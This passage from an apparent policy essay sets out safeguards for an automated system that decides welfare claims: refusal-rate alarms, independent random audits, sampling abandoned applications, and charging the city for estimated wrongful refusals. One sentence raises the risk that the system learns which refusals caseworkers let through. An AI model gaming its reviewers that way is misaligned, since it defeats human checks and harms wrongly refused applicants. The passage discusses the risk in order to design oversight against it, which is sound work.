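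The slow schedule also needs an alarm. The office could return all decisions to caseworkers if the refusal rate moves by more than three points in a week. That alarm would miss a slow drift, because a rate that rises by one point a month is 12 points higher after a year without setting it off. The office should also compare each month's refusal rate with the first month's.

The supplier will reasonably want to train the system on the caseworkers' corrections, but the corrections then stop being an independent check, because the system may learn which refusals caseworkers let through. So the supplier can train on the corrections but must never see the audited claims or the interviews, and the auditors should publish only an overall error rate once a year. The auditors also have to sample abandoned applications, because otherwise the 90-day rule and the audit would both miss people who gave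 up.

None of this changes the city's incentive to save money through wrongful refusals. The national government could change it by charging the city for the total number of wrongful refusals estimated from the audit. If auditors find 40 among 2,000 claims, the best estimate for the whole office is 4,000, and at $3,000 each the city would owe $12 million. It could reduce the bill by finding the wrongly refused households and paying them. The plausible range is roughly 2,800 to 5,200 refusals, so a fair rule might charge for the lower figure. Large bills would also give the city a strong motive to pressure the auditors, so it must not control their budget or appointments.

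As AI improves, the audit should stay affordable as long as a caseworker can decide a claim correctly from its documents. But applicants will use AI too, and forged payslips could mislead the system, the caseworker and the auditor in the same way. Auditors would then have to confirm incomes with employers and banks, which would take longer and cost more.

If the city could afford only one of the five protections, it should keep the random audit. It costs 90 cents per claim, and it can reveal when caseworkers have stopped paying attention or when the 90-day rule is counting people who gave up.
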